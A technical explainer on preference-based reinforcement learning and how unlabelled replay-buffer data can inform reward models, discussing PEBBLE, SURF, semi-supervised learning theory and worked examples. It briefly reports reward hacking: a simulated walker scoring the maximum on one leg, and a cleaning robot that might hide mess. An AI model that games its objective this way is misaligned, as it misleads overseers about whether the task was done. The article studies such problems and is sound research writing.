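# Learning reward models from unlabelled agent trajectories in preference-based reinforcement learning

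## How does an agent learn a reward from preferences, and which of its data go unlabelled?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from a person's comparisons between pieces of its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a hand-written reward function. In both, the agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it receives a state (for a simulated robot, joint angles and velocities) and picks an action (motor torques), and the environment then moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 shrinks the later ones.

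Writing the reward function is the hard part, because an agent often finds a way to score well that the designer didn't intend. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that a simulated walker in one standard benchmark learned to walk on one leg and still earned the maximum score. After 200 comparisons from a person, it walked on both legs.

A trajectory is a record of the states and actions the agent went through, and a segment is a short run of consecutive steps cut from it, often 50 steps long. A person watches two segments as video clips and gives a preference label, which marks the first as better, the second as better, or the two as equal. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these labels to give each state and action a number, and the agent trains on those numbers as if they were the true reward. Many methods also keep the agent's past experience in a replay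 buffer. Off-policy algorithms train on this old experience repeatedly, while on-policy algorithms use only fresh behaviour from the current policy and then discard it.

### From a comparison to a reward

A label compares two segments, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, bridged the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat r_\psi$ for the reward model with weights $\psi$, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0$ for "the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 0". Then

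$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}.$$

Suppose the model's rewards sum to 3 over segment 1 and to 2 over segment 0. The probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

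Training makes the predicted probabilities agree with the labels by minimising a cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{Reward}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the teacher prefers segment 1, and the label $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose segment 1, 0 if the teacher chose segment 0, and 0.5 for a tie. If the teacher prefers segment 1 in the worked pair, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, and a gradient step widens the gap between the two sums. The gradient with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.27. If the teacher prefers segment 0, the loss is about 1.31 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73, so the model changes most when a label contradicts its prediction.

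That force applies equally to the predicted reward of every step in the segment, including steps that had nothing to do with the teacher's choice. One label therefore gives very little information about any one of the hundred steps in a pair of 50-step segments, and the model can only learn which states earned the preference by fitting many comparisons together. The comparisons also leave the level of the rewards undetermined, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes no prediction when the two segments are equally long. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues normalised the model's output before the agent trained on it.

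The scheme worked with few labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the agent close to one that trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games the results were more mixed, even with 5,500 labels from people. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a whole run took between half an hour and five hours of human time. A one-legged hopper with no ready-made reward function learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. However, the scheme needed new labels throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

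### The PEBBLE loop

A reward model that changes during training causes problems for off-policy algorithms, because their stored experience carries rewards from older versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose on-policy algorithms, which meant discarding most of the agent's experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found a simple way around the problem in their method, PEBBLE. Several later methods build on PEBBLE by adding their own reward training.

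The agent first explores with no teacher at all, for 10,000 steps. A randomly initialised policy mostly twitches, and a person shown two clips of twitching has little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for raising the entropy of the states it visits, that is, for spreading its visits widely. The exact entropy is intractable, so the method substitutes a distance. Each state $s_t$ earns

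$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer. A state far from everything in the buffer earns a lot, and a familiar one earns little.

PEBBLE then starts querying the teacher, with a feedback session every 20,000 steps on the locomotion tasks. On the two simpler robots, a total budget of 1,400 labels allows ten sessions of 140 pairs each. PEBBLE draws a large batch of candidate pairs and keeps those whose labels should help most. These are either pairs whose predicted preference probability is near 0.5 or pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees. Both rules beat random choice on a four-legged robot but made no difference on the two simpler robots.

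After each session, PEBBLE trains the reward model by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with minibatches from all the labels so far. It then replaces the stored reward for every transition in the replay buffer with the updated model's prediction. This step is called relabelling, but it involves no preference labels.

Last comes the policy. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that trains two networks. The critic $Q_\theta$ estimates the return that follows from an action, and it learns by minimising

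$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_t\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\tau_t$ is a single transition from the replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$, $r_t$ is the relabelled reward, and $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the next state according to a delayed copy of the critic, with a bonus for keeping the policy random. The actor, which is the policy itself, shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, subject to the same bonus. The agent collects more experience with the new policy, and the loop returns to the queries.

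With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues compared it with Preference PPO, which reimplements the 2017 approach with a newer on-policy algorithm. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. On the four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved PEBBLE's performance considerably, and exploration before the first query improved it further.

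### Scripted teachers, test suites and scores

The labels in those comparisons came from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the environment's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Labels from people would be a better test, but people are slow, and a person's reward function can't be observed to check how well the agent satisfies it. A scripted teacher gives labels instantly, which makes ten runs per setting practical, and its known reward function can be used to evaluate the agent.

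The perfect scripted teacher always picks a winner, however little two clips differ in reward, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the choice between nearly equal clips is close to a coin toss. It also never tires or misreads a clip. In the 2017 robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged "ant" on which people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to favour an upright robot. Experiments with scripted teachers therefore probably somewhat understate how many labels people would need to give, though not by an order of magnitude on tasks like these. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, added scripted teachers that make mistakes, skip queries or declare ties.

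Most of the evidence comes from two suites of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite provides locomotion tasks for a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. Meta-World provides 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Meta-World takes far more labels. PEBBLE's label budgets ran from 400 to 1,400 on locomotion and from 2,500 to 50,000 on manipulation. Each manipulation label also covered only a fifth as much behaviour as a locomotion label, because the manipulation segments were only 10 steps long.

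For locomotion the usual score is the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}.$$

A score of 1 means that an agent trained on the learned reward performs as well as one trained on the original reward. Scores above 1 occur because a learned reward can guide an agent better than the original. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight advantage like this with 1,400 labels. For Meta-World tasks, many papers report the success rate instead.

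Papers also differ in which part of training they score. Lee and colleagues measured B-Pref's scores at convergence. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the ratio at each point of training and averages it over the whole run. An agent that catches up with its reference late in training scores 1 by the first measure and less by the second. Normalised returns from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same task with the same budget.

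### The experience outside the reward loss

In PEBBLE, the critic's loss is an expectation over the replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$, while the reward loss is an expectation over the labelled set $\mathcal{D}$. A transition that is not part of any labelled comparison still gets a predicted reward and trains the policy, but it doesn't affect the reward model's weights. If the predicted reward is wrong, relabelling copies the error into the buffer and the policy trains on it. Only a later label that bears on that transition can correct the prediction.

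The share of experience left out of the reward loss differs between methods. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions, a figure that PEBBLE repeats. Their Atari settings are consistent with it, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step segments cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.55%. The figure does not apply to PEBBLE's own method, which needs far less experience. Its 1,400 comparisons of two 50-step segments cover up to 140,000 steps, and the agent has taken only about 200,000 steps by the tenth session.

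Those 200,000 steps, however, form nearly 8 million possible pairs when cut into 4,000 separate segments, and the teacher has judged only 1,400 of those pairs. If the teacher is consistent, most of the other pairs would be redundant, but sorting 4,000 segments from worst to best can still take about 42,000 comparisons. Everything the agent does after the budget runs out is also unlabelled.

The shortage of labels hurts most at small budgets. Fifty comparisons cover at most 5,000 steps. When Metcalf and colleagues cut PEBBLE's budget from 500 labels to 50, its mean normalised return over ten runs fell from 0.74 to 0.21 on the walker and from 0.86 to 0.35 on the cheetah. On the four-legged robot it fell from 0.56 to 0.38, though the runs varied enough to make that drop less certain. The buffer keeps filling without taking any human time. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) point out in *SURF* that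 it can supply unlimited unlabelled pairs, but the reward model usually learns only from the teacher's labels.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described this problem before PEBBLE, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they asked how to supervise an agent when the judgement that matters is impractical to give often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will do that after every cleaning, and a simpler measure such as "no visible dirt" could lead the robot to hide the mess. They called the general problem scalable oversight, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues later summarised in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as training an agent with sparse human feedback. Amodei and colleagues suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one way to study it,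 crediting the idea largely to an informal essay by their co-author Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is scored on all of them. A baseline that ignores the unlabelled episodes learns very slowly, and the challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task. Their setting uses numerical rewards where PEBBLE uses comparisons, but PEBBLE closely matches their list of possible approaches. Two of these are predicting the reward of unlabelled episodes and using the transitions in those episodes to improve the agent's value estimates, and PEBBLE does both when it relabels the buffer and trains the critic. The list also includes active and semi-supervised learning of the reward predictor itself. PEBBLE chooses its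 queries actively, but it never uses unlabelled segments to train its reward model.

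## Why should an unlabelled trajectory say anything about reward?

It seems wasteful to leave most of the replay buffer out of the reward loss. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, however, unlabelled segments change nothing on their own. Such a learner starts with a prior belief about which reward function $r$ the person has in mind, and multiplies it by the probability of its observations under each candidate. Write $x$ for a pair of segments and $y$ for its label. With labelled pairs $\mathcal{D}$ and unlabelled pairs $\mathcal{U}$, the updated belief is

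$$P(r\mid\mathcal{D},\mathcal{U}) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} P(y\mid x,r)\,p(x)\prod_{x\in\mathcal{U}} p(x).$$

A labelled pair contributes the probability of its label times the probability of the pair, $p(x)$, while an unlabelled pair contributes only $p(x)$. If $p(x)$ is the same under every candidate reward, it cancels when the learner rescales its beliefs to sum to 1, so $P(r\mid\mathcal{D},\mathcal{U}) = P(r\mid\mathcal{D})$.

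Suppose two reward functions are equally likely at first, and the teacher then gives a label that has probability 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second. The odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first. A million unlabelled pairs would multiply both sides of the odds by the same number, so the odds would not change.

Seeger (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, derives this result for classifiers that model only the probability of a label given an input, provided that prior beliefs about the labels and about the inputs are independent. The reward model is such a classifier, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a label from a pair without modelling how the pair arose. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, state more generally that adding unlabelled data to labelled data can help only if what the unlabelled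 data reveal about $p(x)$ is useful for inferring $p(y\mid x)$. Otherwise the unlabelled data bring no improvement and can even reduce accuracy.

Preference labels seem unlikely to meet this condition. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) ties it to the direction of cause and effect. Unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input. Records of undiagnosed patients can help, for example, because illness causes symptoms. But unlabelled inputs shouldn't help when the input causes the label, because the distribution of inputs should then contain no information about the mechanism that turns inputs into labels. Preference labels are of this second kind, since a person watches two clips and then judges them.

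*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) points out a limit to this argument, which is that a model's expected error depends on $p(x)$ as well as on the label probabilities. Unlabelled pairs show which kinds of behaviour are common, and therefore where a mistake in the reward model would matter most. They can help an algorithm choose its queries or decide where to fit the labels most closely, but they don't show which of two segments the person prefers.

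### The agent's behaviour and an expert's

In PEBBLE, $p(x)$ appears to depend on the reward after all, since the agent behaves differently as its reward model changes. But the agent never has access to the person's reward. It trains on the learned reward, which depends only on the labels and behaviour so far and on chance. The probability of a whole training run therefore splits into two products:

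$$P(\text{run}\mid r) = \prod_t p(\tau_t\mid h_t)\;\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,r).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is a transition together with any choice of query at that step, and $h_t$ is the history of behaviour and labels before it. The person's reward $r$ appears only in the label probabilities.

Suppose one person wants a walker to move fast and another wants it to stay upright, but both have given the same answers to the same queries. With the same random seed, the agent behaves identically for both, so its behaviour can't be used to tell which person it is being trained for. Someone watching the walker might notice that it has learned the wrong thing, but they can only pass this on to the reward model by giving a new label.

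Trajectories from a person who is pursuing the goal are different, because that person's own reward shapes them. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with demonstrations of this sort. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and their version uses a model in which an expert produces trajectory $\zeta$ with probability

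$$P(\zeta\mid r) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t)\Big)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This probability depends on the true reward, so a demonstration changes the learner's beliefs about the reward without a preference label. If the environment is deterministic and the expert can choose between two trajectories, with summed rewards of 3 and 2, the formula gives the better one a probability of 0.73, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model does. A demonstration works like a preference for one trajectory over all the available alternatives.

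But the learner has to know that an expert produced the trajectory. Audiffren and colleagues also consider recordings of drivers whose skill nobody has assessed. Some of these drivers may be experts, some may have different aims, and some recordings may be noise. Their method uses these recordings through a separate assumption about similarity, not through the expert formula.

Offline datasets fall somewhere between the agent's behaviour and an expert's. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward.

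This happens because offline algorithms avoid actions that the data don't cover, and people usually collect data with some purpose. In the paper's grid-world example, the agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stops early when a trajectory touches the lava, while a trajectory that reaches the key can stay there. An agent that tries only to remain within recorded behaviour for as long as possible therefore ends up at the key. The policy gets this information from someone's choices about what to record and when to stop, not from the reward model. Li and colleagues warn that this bias can also work against what the user wants. They recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, which seems particularly important for preference-based methods because a good score on such datasets may have little to do with the learned reward.

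### Four segments and one label

The agent's own unlabelled behaviour, then, can inform the reward model only through an added assumption that links behaviour to reward. A small example shows how much work the assumption does. Take four segments of a walker's behaviour and two candidate rewards, one for speed and one for posture, with these sums over each segment:

| Segment | Behaviour | Speed reward | Posture reward |
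|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Fast, upright | 2 | 2 |
| B | Slow, stooped | 1 | 1 |
| C | Fast, stooped | 2 | 1 |
| D | Slow, upright | 1 | 2 |

The teacher has given one label, that A is better than B. Both rewards assign that label a probability of 0.73, so both have a loss of 0.31. For the unlabelled pair C and D, the speed reward gives C a 0.73 chance of being preferred, but the posture reward gives it 0.27. If the two rewards are equally credible, their combined prediction is 0.5.

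Now add a penalty for giving similar segments different rewards. Audiffren and colleagues use a penalty of the form

$$\sum_{\sigma,\sigma'} s(\sigma,\sigma')\,\big(R(\sigma)-R(\sigma')\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the summed reward and $s$ measures similarity, with a weight on the whole sum. To keep the arithmetic simple, set that weight to 1, count each pair once, and let $s$ be 1 for segments with the same speed and 0 otherwise. A then matches C, and B matches D. The speed reward gives matching segments equal sums and pays no penalty. The posture reward pays $(2-1)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$, which raises its total loss to 2.31. In terms of belief, the odds are now $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the speed reward, and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers C to D rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

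If $s$ measured posture instead, A would match D, B would match C, and the same calculation would favour the posture reward just as strongly. The segments and the label are unchanged, so the choice of similarity measure determines which reward is favoured.

A larger buffer can influence the result because it can help define which segments are similar. Under what Chapelle and colleagues call the semi-supervised smoothness assumption, two points that are close together in a region dense with data should have close outputs. By extension, so should two distant points connected by a path through dense regions. Suppose the buffer contains many fast segments, from fully upright to badly stooped, and almost nothing at speeds between fast and slow. A chain of near neighbours then connects A to C but not to D, so the assumption favours the speed reward.

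In image recognition, there is good reason to expect dense regions of the data to match the labels. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where few people write a shape halfway between a 0 and a 1, so the boundary between the classes can pass through a nearly empty region. In a replay buffer, by contrast, density reflects what the agent has been doing most often. An agent that has learned to favour speed fills the buffer with fast behaviour in many postures, and the smoothness assumption then treats that behaviour as support for the speed reward.

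Pairs of segments also lack a natural gap at the point where the preference switches, which is where their true returns are equal. If an algorithm draws both segments independently from one buffer, the density of the difference between their true returns is highest at zero, whatever the distribution of returns. The problem is milder in tasks with clear successes and failures, because a pair with one of each has a difference far from zero.

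Clusters can also stop being separate during training. Audiffren and colleagues describe an earlier method that assumed good and bad trajectories form separate clusters and labelled every newly generated policy as bad. As the policies came to resemble the expert's, their trajectories fell into the good cluster but were still labelled bad, so the assumption failed.

Seeger expresses all such assumptions as a prior over labelling rules that depends on the distribution of inputs. Unlabelled data narrow down that distribution, and therefore the rule. If the assumption is right, the learner can then do well with only a few labels. If it is wrong and the prior enforces it strictly, the learner becomes confident in a poor rule, which Seeger notes happens unexpectedly in practical settings. Mey and Loog report a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always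 some labelling of the unlabelled data for which the semi-supervised solution does worse on those data than the purely supervised one, so using unlabelled data with these classifiers is not guaranteed to be harmless.

### Creating labels and shaping representations

Some methods use their assumption to create labels. They add terms to the reward loss as if a teacher had judged more pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ell(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{x\in\mathcal{U}}\ell(x,\hat y),$$

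where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for one pair, $\hat y$ is a pseudo-label supplied by a model or a rule, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A wrong pseudo-label pushes the reward in the wrong direction, just as a teacher's mistake would.

In SURF, Park and colleagues take the pseudo-labels from the reward model's own confident predictions. Chapelle and colleagues trace this idea, called self-training, back to the 1960s and remark that it is often unclear what the method assumes. Self-training has no effect under a loss that only counts mistakes, because the model already agrees with its own labels. Under cross-entropy, training on a target of 1 where the model predicted 0.73 makes the model more certain, which is useful only if the prediction was right. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies a related method to language-model responses, and its justification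 for the pseudo-labels assumes that the model has already learned to separate better responses from worse ones by a sufficient margin.

Park and colleagues also shift or shorten the clips in a labelled pair slightly and keep the pair's original label. Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *STRAPPER*, object that a tiny difference can reverse a preference, as when one of two nearly identical drives hits a pedestrian. Other methods assign labels by a fixed rule. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people would prefer any trajectory the agent hasn't asked about. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead give every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward.

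Methods that shape the representation use unlabelled data without creating labels for it. They split the reward model into an encoder, which turns a state and action into a vector $z(s,a)$, and a final layer with weights $w$, so that $\hat r(s,a) = w^\top z(s,a)$. They train the encoder on this data through another task, such as predicting the next state, and train the weights on preference labels. In REED, Metcalf and colleagues train the encoder on every transition in the buffer but compute the preference loss only on the labelled pairs.

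The representation affects the reward because a comparison depends only on

$$w^\top\Big(\sum_t z(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t z(s^0_t,a^0_t)\Big).$$

Suppose the encoder in the walker example keeps only speed. Then $w$ is a single number, the label "A is better than B" makes it positive, and the model ranks C above D without a pseudo-label. A compact representation reduces the number of labels needed because there are fewer weights to learn.

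The two approaches also recover from mistakes differently. Suppose the teacher later says that D is better than C. A method that created the opposite label can delete it and retrain. If an encoder has discarded posture, no value of $w$ can fit both of the teacher's answers unless the labels can also change the encoder.

Finding a compact representation is not enough to speed up learning. Mey and Loog describe a regression result in which knowing that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface did not improve the best achievable error rate unless the outputs also varied smoothly along that surface. For a reward model, this means that the person must place similar value on behaviours with nearby representations. Contrastive losses, which pull the representations of matching items together and push others apart, rely on the same assumption. So does the similarity penalty from the walker example,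 but it acts directly on the reward.

| Assumption | Example | Use of unlabelled data | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions are right | Park and colleagues | Creates labels | The model is confident about behaviour unlike any it has labels for |
| Similar pairs get the same preference | Park and colleagues | Creates labels | One small difference decides the preference |
| Unqueried behaviour is good | Verma and colleagues | Creates labels | The agent still performs badly |
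| Data known to be poor deserve low reward | Yu and colleagues | Creates reward labels | Good behaviour also gets the lowest reward, and the extra data are too few to compensate |
| States linked by the dynamics have related rewards | Metcalf and colleagues | Shapes the representation | One step separates a safe state from a disastrous one |
| Behaviour that looks alike is valued alike | Audiffren and colleagues | Shapes the reward directly, or the representation in contrastive methods | The similarity measure leaves out something people care about |

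Labels could test some of these assumptions, but testing uses part of the feedback budget. If a method sets aside 10 of its 50 labels and its predictions are right 90% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points. The labels must also cover the confident predictions that self-training relies on. PEBBLE favours uncertain pairs in its queries, so its labelled set contains few of these predictions, and checking them would take extra queries on pairs the model already seems certain about.

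## Can the reward model label the unlabelled pairs itself?

Once a reward model has learned from some labels, it can predict the teacher's answer for any pair of segments in the replay buffer. In SURF, Park and colleagues use the most confident of these predictions as extra labels. SURF changes only the reward training in PEBBLE.

### A training step in SURF

At each feedback session, SURF chooses pairs for the teacher by ensemble disagreement. It also draws a much larger set of unlabelled pairs from the buffer at random, with 100 for every labelled pair if the total budget is under 1,000 labels and ten for every labelled pair otherwise. Each gradient step on the reward model then goes as follows:

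1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. Crop both segments of each labelled pair in time, and keep the teacher's label.
3. Predict the preference for each full, uncropped unlabelled pair. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is 1 if the model favours segment 1 and 0 if it favours segment 0.
4. Drop every unlabelled pair whose favoured segment has a predicted probability at or below a threshold $\tau$.
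5. Crop the remaining unlabelled pairs in time, and keep their pseudo-labels.
6. Update the reward model on both kinds of pair.

Written with $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one pair, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{U}}\big[\ell(x,\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{1}(P_\psi[\text{favoured segment wins}]>\tau)\big],$$

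where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The loss weight $\lambda$ is 1. The threshold is 0.999 for two of the manipulation tasks and the cheetah, and 0.99 for the rest. Most of the procedure follows FixMatch, a 2020 method for training image classifiers with few labels. SURF never stores its pseudo-labels. It works them out again at every gradient step, so a pair can drop out or change its label as the model changes.

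The cropping is new. Each segment is 60 steps long. SURF picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, uses it for both segments, and picks a separate starting point in each. The lengths have to match because the model compares the summed rewards of the two segments. If every step had a reward of 0.1, a 55-step crop would score one point higher than a 45-step crop, and the model would give it a 0.73 probability of being preferred just because it is longer. One labelled pair yields 1,441 different crops, but they overlap so heavily that they help far less than 1,441 separate labels would.

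Cropping leaves the label unchanged, so it is a form of consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give the same answer for an input and a slightly altered copy. For an unlabelled pair, the reward model labels the full segments and is then trained to predict that label from the cropped ones, which brings the two predictions closer.

### How hard does a pseudo-label pull?

A threshold of 0.99 sounds strict. The Bradley–Terry formula shows what it means in terms of reward, by a calculation that is not in the SURF paper. Write $\Delta$ for the summed reward of segment 1 minus that of segment 0, and $p$ for the predicted probability that segment 1 wins. Then $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $p-y$. For a pair that the model already predicts correctly, this gives:

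| Pair | Probability of the given label | Reward gap | Size of gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Pseudo-labelled | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| Pseudo-labelled | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| Pseudo-labelled | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

SURF's reward model limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 60-step segments can differ by up to 120. A gap of 4.6, enough for 99% confidence, needs an average difference of only 0.077 per step, less than 4% of the per-step range. Because the perfect scripted teacher never contradicts itself, widening the gaps always lowers the loss on labelled pairs. With a hundred labels to fit, a model can become 99% confident well before its predictions are 99% accurate.

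The gradients from pseudo-labelled pairs, however, are tiny. A pair that passes the 0.99 threshold contributes a gradient of at most 0.01, a thirtieth of that from a labelled pair predicted at 0.7. At 0.999, it contributes only a three-hundredth as much as the labelled pair. Using four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one doesn't make up the difference, because the objective averages over the unlabelled pairs.

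Such weak labels could help partly because of cropping, since the model may be much less certain about the cropped pair than about the full pair that produced the label. If all 60 steps contribute equally to a gap of 4.6, a 50-step crop keeps 3.8 of it, so the prediction falls to 0.98 and the gradient doubles to 0.02. If the whole gap comes from five excellent steps at the end of the better segment, a crop that misses them can leave no gap. The model then predicts 0.5 for a pair labelled 1, and the gradient is 0.5, larger than for the labelled pair in the table. This update raises the reward of the steps before the excellent ones, which could help an agent that still has to learn how to reach them.

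But cropping can't be the whole explanation, because pseudo-labels also helped without it. When Park and colleagues added only pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, the walker trained with 100 labels learned faster and reached better final performance. The same was true of two Meta-World tasks, Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000. Cropping alone also helped, and combining the two worked best. In the runs without cropping, each pseudo-label's influence on the reward model was still limited to the values in the table.

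The timing of the pseudo-labels' effect may matter more. Early in reward training, the model typically gives the teacher's choice in a labelled pair a probability of about 0.7. Once it has fitted the labelled pairs to 0.99 as well, the labelled and unlabelled loss terms affect it about equally, and the unlabelled pairs cover far more behaviour. SURF draws 10,000 unlabelled pairs for a budget of 100 labels. PEBBLE asks the teacher about pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, so each new batch of labels strongly affects predictions for unusual behaviour and could disturb those for ordinary behaviour. Confident pseudo-labels could also help preserve what the model has already learned, because each one slightly counteracts that disturbance.

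Park and colleagues describe the effect as entropy minimisation, meaning training makes the predictions on unlabelled pairs more certain. In image recognition, this relies on a gap between classes. Pairs of segments have no such gap, so the argument applies to them only weakly.

None of the ablations measures how often the pseudo-labels are right or how many pairs pass the threshold, so they don't show which explanation is correct. An easy control would be to multiply the rewards in PEBBLE's preference predictor by a constant greater than 1, which would also make its predictions more certain but wouldn't add any training pairs.

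### SURF against PEBBLE

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks, with a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The teacher gave 100 or 1,000 labels for locomotion and 400 to 10,000 for manipulation. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all nine tasks. On four of the six manipulation tasks, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

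The best-known result is for Window Open, in which the robot arm has to slide a window open. With 400 labels, SURF succeeded almost every time, as did the agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. Park and colleagues point out that PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels for comparable performance in its original paper.

That ratio probably overstates the saving. The original PEBBLE experiments tried no manipulation budget smaller than 2,500 labels, so they don't show that 1,500 would have failed. SURF also used longer clips. Its 400 comparisons of 60-step segments cover up to 48,000 steps of behaviour, while PEBBLE's 2,500 comparisons of 10-step segments cover at most 50,000. Each answer about a longer clip may be more useful, and that benefit doesn't come from pseudo-labels. The comparison at 400 labels is much better evidence, because PEBBLE used 50-step segments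 there.

SURF also worked when the agent saw camera images instead of joint angles and positions. With 200 labels, the walker did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues had to adjust some settings for images, using only one unlabelled pair per labelled pair in each batch. On the walker and the four-legged robot, they also cut the loss weight to 0.1 and cropped less.

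Most of SURF's ablations used the walker with state inputs and 100 labels. With the walker, SURF beat PEBBLE at every budget tested from 50 to 400 labels, and its advantage was largest at 50 and 100. The pseudo-labels therefore helped most when the model that produced them had learned the least, so a poor initial model didn't ruin training on this task.

Changing the number of unlabelled pairs per labelled pair from one to four made little difference. At seven, performance dropped slightly, possibly because the model overfitted to the unlabelled data, as Park and colleagues suspect. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 all worked, but 0.95 was worse. Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between only two outcomes calls for a higher threshold than the 0.95 common in image recognition. However, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 both lets in more doubtful labels and raises the strongest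 possible pull from 0.01 to 0.05. Lowering the loss weight along with the threshold could separate these effects. The loss weight mattered more than the other settings, and Park and colleagues expect that tuning it would improve their results.

The choice of alteration mattered too. Multiplying every state in a segment by the same random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 improved on PEBBLE, but less than cropping did. Adding random noise to the states made PEBBLE worse. Combining either with cropping did no better than cropping alone. So altered copies of a segment help only if the alteration suits the task, and we can't tell in advance from these results whether it will.

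### The similarity trap

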